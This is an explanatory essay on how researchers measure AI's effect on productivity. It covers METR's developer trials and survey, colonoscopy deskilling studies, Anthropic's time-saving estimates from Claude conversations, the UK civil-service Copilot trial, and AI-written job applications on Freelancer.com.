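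METR also had trouble timing the AI work. Several developers used agents, programs that carry out a long job on their own, and switched to something else while the agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Logging the whole wait would make AI look slower than it was. Others said that using AI also changed the finished work, for instance how many tests they wrote.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI sped up these developers. Selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but that minority may include the developers who gain most from AI.

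In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tries to estimate how large the error might be. TFD calculates that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole second trial, by 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that it would save them at least an hour, and by 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of all tasks and developers are missing, and the missing ones resemble the biggest gainers in the data, the overall saving is about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that lean towards large savings, but the true figure could be higher than 20%, because the tasks that developers withheld may have had larger savings than any they entered, as in the example above.

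### What METR tried instead

METR listed six other ways to measure the effect of AI on developers:

- shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay
- records of how people use AI in their ordinary work
- questionnaires
- experiments in which everyone does the same set task
- tests of what AI agents can do alone
- experiments that assign each person to work with or without AI throughout

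Assigning people rather than individual tasks to each condition would stop participants from withholding particular tasks, but more people would probably refuse to join, and the researchers would need more participants to detect the same effect.

METR has since tried giving participants a fixed task. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

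Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removed the developers' main reason for staying away. But the baseline is now an earlier AI model. To get the gain over unaided work, an analyst would have to multiply 1.8 by the gain from Opus 4.6 over no AI, the kind of number METR could not get from its second trial.

Testing agents alone avoids recruiting developers for a comparison, but researchers still need to know how long the tasks take people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. The paper reports that the abilities models need for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

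METR also estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

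This comparison uses the company's own past as the baseline, so METR had to rule out other causes such as faster growth in computing power. Outsiders can't fully check how well it did so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative.

### Asking workers how much AI helps

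A survey doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected value to rise less than speed, because people also use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before.

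Respondents had to guess how long last month's work would have taken without AI, and people are bad at this. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points, and METR knows of no other study that collected both opinions and measurements from the same people. The survey respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, though the developers METR timed that spring worked more slowly with AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but the mismatch is a reason to be wary of its larger figures for 2026.

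METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, and those with strong views about AI were probably more likely to do so. The survey may have attracted the developers who rely on AI most, many of whom the second trial lost.

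METR also asked how much salary people would give up to keep AI at work for a month. The median answer was 29% of a month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence, because nobody had to pay, some people offered more than their whole estimated salary, and employers receive much of the tools' value. It suggests improving the survey by actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month, as the social media researchers did with Facebook and Instagram.

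### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

Selection probably led METR to underestimate how useful AI was to its developers. In medicine, researchers have found a possible error that would instead overstate AI's usefulness.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

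Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 for a randomised trial. The date of the examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before and after the AI arrived. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were getting used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the study.

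| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with an interval from 1.6 to 10.5. A researcher who saw only the last two rows, as in an ordinary randomised trial, would conclude that AI raised detection by 2.9 points. Compared with the same doctors before they had AI, detection with AI was 3.1 points lower. The two figures differ by the 6 points that the unaided doctors lost:

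measured benefit (2.9) = change from the old baseline (−3.1) + fall in unaided detection (6.0)

With this many patients, either of the first two numbers could be due to chance. But in any trial where the control group has got worse, each point of lost skill adds a point to the measured benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the gain in earlier research. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If we take the Polish result at face value and assume, as an extreme case, that every control group in those trials had lost 6 points, the real gain would be only about 2 points.

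A hospital deciding whether to buy the system should compare the first and third rows of the table, while one deciding whether to switch it off should compare the second and third, because its doctors would start from 22.4%. On these numbers, adopting the AI was a mistake, but switching it off would also be a mistake, at least until the doctors recovered their old rate.

### Other reasons the rate could have fallen

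The before-and-after comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones. More of them were men, who have adenomas more often, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have adenomas less often. After the researchers adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than in the earlier period. They could not adjust properly for the reason for each examination, because they did not know it for more than a third of patients.

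The two centres with the highest rates before the AI arrived had the largest falls. This would happen if doctors there had relied on the AI most, but also if the centres' autumn rates had been high by chance and then returned to normal. The average also depends heavily on the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. By simple weighting, they account for about two-thirds of the total fall. The 14 men's rate fell by 2.9 points, which could be chance.

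The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation as another possible cause. The endoscopist study was the only one in which the reviewers found direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

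### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, which they could record without waiting for laboratory results. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

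| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI and did not fall below their starting rate when they lost access to it. Their apparent gain at the end almost disappears once the researchers allow for differences between doctors, because those who started with low rates did fewer of the last examinations. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed.

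This is good evidence against a large permanent loss, though a smaller one remains possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. Trainees also improve with practice, which could hide some loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI arrived.

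Other evidence suggests that AI can help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees taught with AI later performed better on quality measures than those taught conventionally, though the study included only six doctors.

The Norwegian and Polish results may both be right. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may be temporary. A doctor used to having AI point things out might search less carefully on a day without it, then recover after a few months of working alone. Even a temporary effect would distort trials that switch AI on and off from day to day, because doctors in the control group still use AI on other days,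 as the Polish doctors did.

### Recording unaided performance before rollout

The remedy is to measure how people perform before they start using AI, as Pedersen and colleagues did for each doctor. Budzyń and colleagues could detect a fall in performance only because the Polish centres had kept records from before they introduced AI.

Earlier records alone don't rule out any of the rival explanations. The Polish centres started using AI within three weeks of one another, so the end of screening affected all of them at nearly the same stage. If they had started several months apart, the researchers could have compared centres that had AI with centres still waiting for it in the same season. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in random order. These trials also need a measurement from before anyone has used AI, since any loss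 of skill could carry over into the next unaided period.

Hospitals can also keep measuring unaided work after rollout. The Decoder reports that experts want doctors to practise regularly without AI, and records from those sessions would show what would happen if the system were withdrawn. However, patients whom the AI would have helped on those days would go without that help.

Software developers would find it harder to keep such a record. Colonoscopies change little from year to year, so a detection rate from 2021 remains a useful baseline for some time. Developers' tasks change with their tools, so the unaided times from METR's first trial are a poor guide to how long a task from late 2026 would take without AI. To update its baseline, a firm would have to keep paying people to do some current work without AI, and METR expects such comparisons to become more expensive as the gap between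 aided and unaided work grows.

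## Time saved in Claude conversations

AI companies have records of what people ask their systems to do, so they can estimate the time saved without paying anyone to work unaided, as METR had to. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, did this with 100,000 conversations and calculated that AI could double the recent growth rate of American labour productivity. But the records show what people do now that they have AI, including some work they would never have done without it.

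### From chat logs to national productivity

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had Claude estimate, for each conversation, how long a competent professional would have taken to do the work alone and how long the user took with Claude's help. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours alone, and Claude cut task times by about 80%.

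The researchers then matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of what people in each occupation do. Claude estimated how much of their time people spend on each task. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Tamkin and McCrory weighted each task by its share of the occupation's time and by the occupation's share of all US wages. They assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the sample.

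METR condenses the calculation into one line. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of wage-weighted work, and they do them five times as fast, so

gain = 0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177

METR puts the total gain in labour productivity at roughly 17%. Anthropic assumed that the whole economy would take ten years to adopt the tools, and spreading the gain over that period gives its headline figure of about 1.8 percentage points a year. American labour productivity has grown by 1.8% a year since 2019. Anthropic did not offer its estimate as a forecast, because the calculation assumes that models never improve.

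The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem and the assumption that people keep spending the same share of their time on a task after it gets faster, just as the buyers in the translation example kept spending the same sum after the price halved.

Claude's time estimates are rough. Anthropic checked them against 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, and on a logarithmic scale the correlation was 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own forecasts. The estimates also can't account for the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found smaller savings, from 14% to 56%, and that some have found that AI slowed people down.

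### The 2026 revisions

In January Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis with a million chat conversations and a million records from its API, the interface businesses use to build Claude into their own software. The starting estimate was again 1.8 points for both, but it changed a lot under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Added labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
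| Savings reduced by how often Claude fails | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| Tasks replace each other poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Tasks replace each other poorly, and Claude sometimes fails | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Tasks replace each other easily (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Original method, counting very rare tasks | About 5 |

The elasticity matters because a teacher who plans lessons faster still has to teach them. If planning can't replace teaching, the hours in the classroom limit the gain.

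The last row appears only in a footnote. A sample ten times as large picks up many rare tasks that the first sample missed, so Anthropic had to decide how often a task must occur to count. It chose a minimum of 200 conversations in a million because that reproduced the earlier figure of 1.8. Without this minimum, 15 conversations about a task are enough to credit everyone in the occupation with the full speedup on it.

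By June, people were giving Claude long jobs to do on its own, and Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

In May 2026 METR separated three things that people mean when they say AI makes them more productive:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster someone could do, with AI, the tasks they did before they had it.
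- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer the tasks they do now would take without AI.
- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output is for the same hours of work.

METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In its example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

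Her old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. Her new tasks would take 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. METR supposes that a day's value is the square root of documents times pull requests, so the value of her day rose from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, a gain of 41%.

The order follows from her choices. With AI, she could have done 5.33 of each in the same eight hours, a third more than before. She chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least as much, and her gain is at least 33%. Before AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new workload in a day. She chose four of each instead, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, and her gain is at most 50%.

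In METR's more extreme example, the time needed for a pull request falls from five hours to one. The worker used to complete four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and now completes four of each.

| Time per pull request | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour to 30 minutes | +33% | +41% | +50% |
| 5 hours to 1 hour | +67% | +124% | +200% |

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, trace the result to A. A. Konüs, who proved it for the cost of living in 1924. To measure a rise in the cost of living, statisticians can price the basket of goods people used to buy or the basket they buy now. The old basket overstates the rise because people switch away from goods that have become expensive, and the new basket understates it. METR's measures use hours instead of prices, and since AI lowers the hours, the old basket understates the gain. When the saving comes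 from one task, the two measures correspond to the savings on the old and new quantities in the translation example, and the true gain lies between them.

### Cadillac tasks

Anthropic weighted its time savings by how long people spent on tasks before AI, so its 17% estimate ought to be a lower bound. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from the particular requests people bring to Claude, and Anthropic applies it to all work under the same O*NET heading.

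Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on documents, all of them delicate letters that AI can't speed up. With Claude, she spends nine hours on letters and one hour producing summaries of long reports, which would have taken her five hours by hand. Her conversations show a fivefold speedup, so Anthropic's method would treat all ten hours as five times as productive. But she never used to write the summaries, so they were not worth five hours of letters to her, though they are worth at least the hour she now gives them. Her gain is therefore between nothing and four hours' worth of letters, or at most 40%.

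METR calls work like these summaries a Cadillac task when it adds little value and people do it only because AI has made it quick. The name comes from a draft by Cunningham (2026), a METR researcher. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota, rather than one that makes every car cheaper. A Toyota owner who switches gains something, but much less than the old difference in price. Cunningham also imagines a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. If someone then spends 1% of their income on gold, the same basket of goods would previously have cost about twice their income, but they are not twice as well off.

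Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first try. Months of work now took minutes, but he had not bothered to write such apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

The effect of a given speedup therefore depends on when the analyst measures people's time. Cunningham calculates the gain in output when tasks that take up 10% of someone's time become five times as fast:

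| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 10% of time before AI | 10% of time after AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

Cunningham guesses that AI mostly helps with tasks that substitute easily for others. If so, an analyst who looks at how people spend their time today should expect a gain nearer the bottom of the right-hand column.

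METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applies Anthropic's method to 5,305 sessions in which seven METR employees used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It estimates that they worked between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, which METR treats as an upper bound. In a check of eight pull requests, the employee would not have done 3.5 of them without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the time the whole batch would have taken by hand. In an Anthropic staff survey, the share of work that would not have been done without AI was 27%.

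Epoch AI, a research group, used a similar method on 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days produced changes that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could have done that much in a day without AI, so the work on those days must differ from what the contributors would have done without it. Epoch AI tells readers to treat the estimates only as an upper bound.

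Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate the gain in value from an increase in code output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and nothing else got faster, the square-root formula gives a √8-fold gain in value, or about 2.8 times. That assumes a line of code is worth as much as before. But developers in METR's first trial wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and Kwa's colleagues now generate tools they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project. Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times.

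### When the order can fail

METR's inequality describes people who divide their time well and know how much AI helps with each task. It can fail in several ways:

- People may misjudge the speedup, as the developers in METR's first trial did.
- They may spend time on AI now in order to learn skills that will pay off later.
- They may choose work because they enjoy it, or because a manager has told them to use AI, even when other work would be worth more.
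- Analysts have no standard way to divide a job into tasks, and different divisions give different answers.
- Doing twice as much of everything may not be worth twice as much. In that case the uplift in value depends on whether the analyst starts from the old level of output or the new one, and a single figure need not lie between the two bounds.

If people are wrong about which tasks AI speeds up, their uplift on new tasks can be lower than their uplift on old tasks, and their uplift in value can be lower than both. Suppose the engineer in METR's first example wrongly thinks that AI speeds up documents, so she writes seven documents and two pull requests. Her uplift on old tasks is still 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take nine without it, an uplift of 12.5%, and the value of her day's work falls by about 6%.

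The inequality also covers only one person dividing up their day. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces. A firm that moves work between people may gain more than we would estimate from any individual's task list.

### Twenty-six minutes a day in the civil service

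The British government made a similar calculation from a survey. From October to December 2024 it gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. The average user saved 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025). The survey, which about 7,100 users answered, asked them to pick a range, from under five minutes to over an hour. The analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes.

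Saving 26 minutes a day adds up to 13 days over a working year. The Government Digital Service cautioned that readers need other evidence to judge what such savings are worth. Microsoft rounded the total up to nearly two weeks and called it a "significant productivity boost". The Department for Work and Pensions reported savings of 19 minutes a day from its own longer trial with 3,549 staff (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*).

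The Department for Business and Trade took part in the cross-government trial with 1,000 licences and ran its own, more detailed evaluation. For its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), officials kept a diary for a week and recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long it would have taken without it. They also noted whether they used the result and whether they had done the task only because they had Copilot. If they had discarded the result or would not otherwise have done the task, the analysts counted the time as a loss.

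Suppose an official spends 20 minutes making an illustration with Copilot that would have taken two hours by hand, and that she would not have made otherwise. Multiplying tasks by time saved gives a gain of 100 minutes. The old-task measure gives zero, because the illustration was not part of her old work. The department would record a loss of 20 minutes. That loss is too large if she spends her time sensibly, because the illustration must then be worth at least 20 minutes of her time. It may be about right if she is just playing with a new tool.

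After these adjustments, the department still found that Copilot saved a little time on most kinds of task, especially written work, but made scheduling and image generation slower. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that slides took over seven minutes less to make on average, but their quality was worse, so they needed corrections.

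The department found no evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. This is weak evidence that productivity did not rise, because the department interviewed only six of those colleagues, about 70% of the licence holders were volunteers, and 32% of participants returned a diary. But the survey that produced the 26-minute figure didn't measure output either. Over 70% of its respondents agreed that Copilot let them spend less time on mundane work and more on strategic work, but nobody checked whether the strategic work got done or was useful.

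### Reporting both baskets

The simplest remedy is to publish both the uplift on old tasks and the uplift on new tasks, as lower and upper bounds on the gain in value. The gap between them also shows how much people have changed what they do. In METR's first example the bounds are 33% and 50%, and either would be a tolerable estimate. In the second they are 67% and 200%, and publishing only one could badly mislead readers.

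In both examples, the square root of the product of the two uplifts equals the exact gain in value (√(1.33 × 1.5) = 1.41, and √(1.67 × 3) = 2.24). This works because the engineer splits her time evenly under the square-root formula. With Cadillac tasks, the upper bound can be arbitrarily large, so an average of the two uplifts would be far too high.

An upper bound on the time saved is easy to get from chat logs. For the lower bound, researchers need to know what people did before AI and how much faster AI makes all of it, including tasks they never bring to a chatbot. O*NET describes work from before AI, but its headings are too broad to separate writing letters from writing summaries. In the Department for Business and Trade's diary study, officials marked the tasks they did only because of Copilot, so the analysts could have reported rough versions of both bounds, one leaving those tasks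 out and one counting them in full.

When there is no such record, Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would still do without AI, or requiring them to complete a five-minute puzzle before each task and seeing which tasks they drop. If an official stops making illustrations because of the puzzle, each one was worth less to her than the time she spent on it plus five minutes, no matter how many hours it would have taken by hand.

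## AI-written job applications on Freelancer.com

Estimates of time saved with Claude add up what each user gains, which makes sense only if one person's gain doesn't make other people worse off. Job applications are different because a freelancer who wins a contract thanks to a better letter written by AI has usually taken it from another applicant.

Two teams of economists have studied AI-written job applications on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers around the world bid for them. One team measured how an AI writing tool affected the workers who used it. The other estimated how the whole market changes when employers can no longer learn anything from cover letters.

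### Why a letter was worth reading

An employer on the site sees each applicant's price, past reviews, country and a short letter, but not how good the applicant is. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence argued that people can reveal a hidden ability by doing something that takes effort or money, provided that it takes able people less. Economists call this signalling.

Suppose a job would leave a programmer $100 better off, and a letter tailored to the job raises her chance of getting it from 2% to 5%. The letter is then worth $3 to her. If she knows the subject, writing it might take $2 worth of her time. A weaker programmer would have to look things up, which might cost him $4, so he sends a standard letter instead. The employer can therefore treat a tailored letter as a sign of ability, even if the letter itself is of no use. If AI cuts the cost to ten cents for both programmers, both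 send a tailored letter, and the employer can't tell them apart.

### What the tool did for its users

On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer, which drafts a letter from the job post with one click. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had used it. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. After the launch, workers used the tool for 17% of all letters. The paper measured how closely a letter was tailored to the job post by how many words they shared, giving rare words more weight.

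The researchers used difference-in-differences. They took the change in callbacks (an employer opening a private chat) among workers whose plans included the tool, and subtracted the change among workers whose plans did not. This method assumes that, without the tool, callbacks would have changed by the same amount in both groups. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool's launch, and the two groups may have used it to different degrees, so the researchers allowed for a one-time change in the callback gap between the groups when GPT-4 came out. Without that adjustment, the estimated effect would have been almost twice as large.

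Access to the tool raised the chance of a callback by 0.43 percentage points. Most workers with access still wrote most of their letters themselves, and access led to AI use in only an estimated 12% of applications. If the whole gain came from those applications, an AI-written letter raised the chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points from a base of 7.02%, an increase of about half.

This estimate is uncertain. Cui and colleagues call it significant only at the 10% level, though the standard error they report would usually make it just significant at the stricter 5% level. The effect also faded after two months, although the letters stayed as well tailored. Employers may have learned to recognise AI letters. The estimates for job offers, which matter more to workers, were too imprecise to show whether there was an effect.

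### How much came from rivals

Suppose 100 people apply for work, employers call back ten of them, and half of the applicants then get an AI tool. If six of the ten callbacks now go to the 50 users, the users' callback rate rises from 10% to 12% and the others' rate falls from 10% to 8%. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of four percentage points, but the users' rate rose by only two, and the applicants as a group gained nothing. Donaldson and Hornbeck found the same problem when one county's railroad took trade from another county's port.

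Workers with access to the tool sent about 85% of applications. If the number of callbacks were fixed, the 0.43-point gap would consist of a gain of about 0.06 points for them and a loss of about 0.37 points for everyone else. This is an extreme case, since an employer can message one more applicant. The estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, because the method subtracts the change among workers without the tool, so their losses make the estimate larger. Cui and colleagues instead describe it as a lower bound because the effect on rivals is negative.

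Workers without the tool also lose, because employers suspect that good letters were written with AI. In the researchers' model, the quality of a letter depends on the worker's productivity, luck, and a fixed boost if the worker has AI. Suppose that productivity and luck each have a standard deviation of one unit, the boost is also one unit, and half of applicants have AI. Before AI, an employer who reads a letter one unit better than average expects the worker to be half a unit more productive than average. After AI arrives, an employer who reads the same letter puts the chance that the writer had AI at 56% and lowers her estimate to 0.22 units, even if the applicant wrote the letter without AI.

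The data fit this account. After the launch, the link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened by 51%, and the link with offers weakened by 79%. Cui and colleagues report that employers relied slightly more on the site's review scores when choosing whom to contact, but not when choosing whom to hire.

The share of jobs that led to a callback, an award or a completed contract did not measurably change. This finding comes from a simple chart of the market before and after the launch, with no comparison group. The chart also counts a job with three callbacks the same as a job with one. But each job normally goes to one person, so if the number of awards was flat, any extra contracts that users won would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

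### A simulated market without letters

Counting jobs does not show whether the right people got them. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. They had an AI model grade cover letters on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the job post, and gave the most weight to customisation.

Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a cover letter one standard deviation better improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on an application wrote better letters, and if they got the job, they were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. By spring 2024, the same improvement in a letter was worth only about $15. Among letters written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer scored lower,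 and a high score no longer predicted that the worker would finish the job with a five-star rating.

Galdin and Silbert then built a structural model, a set of equations describing how workers and employers make choices. They estimated its unknown quantities from data before ChatGPT, changed one feature of the market, and calculated the result. In the model, a worker chooses a bid and an amount of effort to get the highest value of

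chance of winning × (bid − cost of doing the job) − cost of writing the letter

The economists can observe bids, time spent and how often workers win jobs, but not the two costs. They infer the costs by assuming each worker has made the best choice.

Suppose a worker bids $100, has a 2% chance of winning, and would lose 0.04 percentage points of that chance for each dollar she added. Raising her bid by a dollar would gain her two cents on average and cost her 0.04% of her profit from the job. If $100 is her best bid, these amounts are equal, so her profit must be $50 and the job must cost her $50. If another minute on her letter would raise her chance by half a percentage point, that minute would be worth 25 cents to her. She stopped writing, so it must also cost her about 25 cents. A worker who reaches that point after two minutes finds writing easier than one who reaches it after 30 seconds,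 so the model gives the first worker a higher ability.

Galdin and Silbert next calculated the average ability of applicants with each letter score and used employers' choices to estimate what they would pay for it. One standard deviation of ability was worth about $52 to employers. Reputation, country and speed of response explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers had little besides the letter to judge ability by.

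Finally, they removed letters from the model. Workers could choose only a bid, and employers judged each applicant by the average ability of people with similar reputations, countries and response times. Fogel removed railroads from the economy of 1890 in much the same way, although here the economists had to imagine the world with AI.

In this market, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average winning bids fell by 5%. Worker surplus fell by 4%. Employer surplus rose by less than 1%, because lower prices made up for weaker hires. Total surplus fell by 1%.

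Able workers tended to have higher costs, perhaps because they had better alternatives, so they could not win by undercutting others. The 1% loss already accounts for the time workers saved by not writing letters. An analyst who counted only that time would have recorded a gain.

### Checking the simulation against the market

The simulation uses no data from after ChatGPT's release, because Galdin and Silbert's method requires letters to signal ability, and they think letters no longer did after the release. But their sample includes 20 months after the release, so we can compare some of the simulated changes with real ones.

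| | Simulated change without letters | Recorded change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average winning bid | −4.9% | −4.6% |
| Share of jobs filled | −1.5% | About −3% |
| Applications per job | None, by assumption | From 29 to 63 |
| Value of a letter one standard deviation better | Falls to zero | From about $26 to $15 |

The fall in winning bids matches the simulation almost exactly, but this is weak evidence for it, because the number of applicants doubled and more competition would lower bids anyway. The value of a good letter fell by less than half, so the simulation probably exaggerates the effect of lost signals in those 20 months. It may be more accurate now that more people use better tools. It also leaves out any improvement in the work itself, though AI may have made weak programmers better at coding as well as at applying.

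The table can't show whether employers hired fewer able workers, because nobody observes ability directly. The model infers it from the time people spent on letters, so the workers classed as able are bound to lose out when letters disappear. The five-star ratings suggest that the inferred ability reflects a real difference between workers. Galdin and Silbert accept that the direction of the result was predictable from the model, but say that its size was not.

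One study found no change in hiring and the other found a loss, but both can be right if about as many people get hired and the best applicants are chosen less often. The simulated share of jobs filled falls only from 40.9% to 40.2%, which would be hard to see in Cui and colleagues' charts.

### When letters stay informative

AI can strengthen or weaken signals of skill, depending on whether skilled or unskilled people gain more from it. Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School explains this in an interview with Benzell and Fradkin in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a podcast episode named after a paper he wrote with two colleagues. If a strong applicant's letter would score 8 and a weak one's 4, and AI adds 1 point to the first and 4 to the second, the gap shrinks from four points to one. If AI adds 4 to the first and 1 to the second, the gap grows to seven, and employers should encourage applicants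 to use it. Cowgill suggests that the gap may grow with AI art, where trained artists can describe what they want more precisely. The gap is more likely to grow when the test has no maximum score.

In 2023, Cowgill and colleagues asked people with experience in data science or consulting to pitch for a job in their own field and for one in a field they didn't know, and then to improve the pitches with ChatGPT. People with hiring experience tried to pick out the real experts, knowing which applicants had access to AI. Their accuracy fell by 4% to 9%, because weak pitches improved a lot and strong ones only a little. An experiment with business ideas and investors had a similar result. The participants came from a website that pays people to take part in research and weren't applying for real jobs, so Fradkin argues that the exact percentages mean little, and Cowgill agrees that the study is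 a proof of concept.

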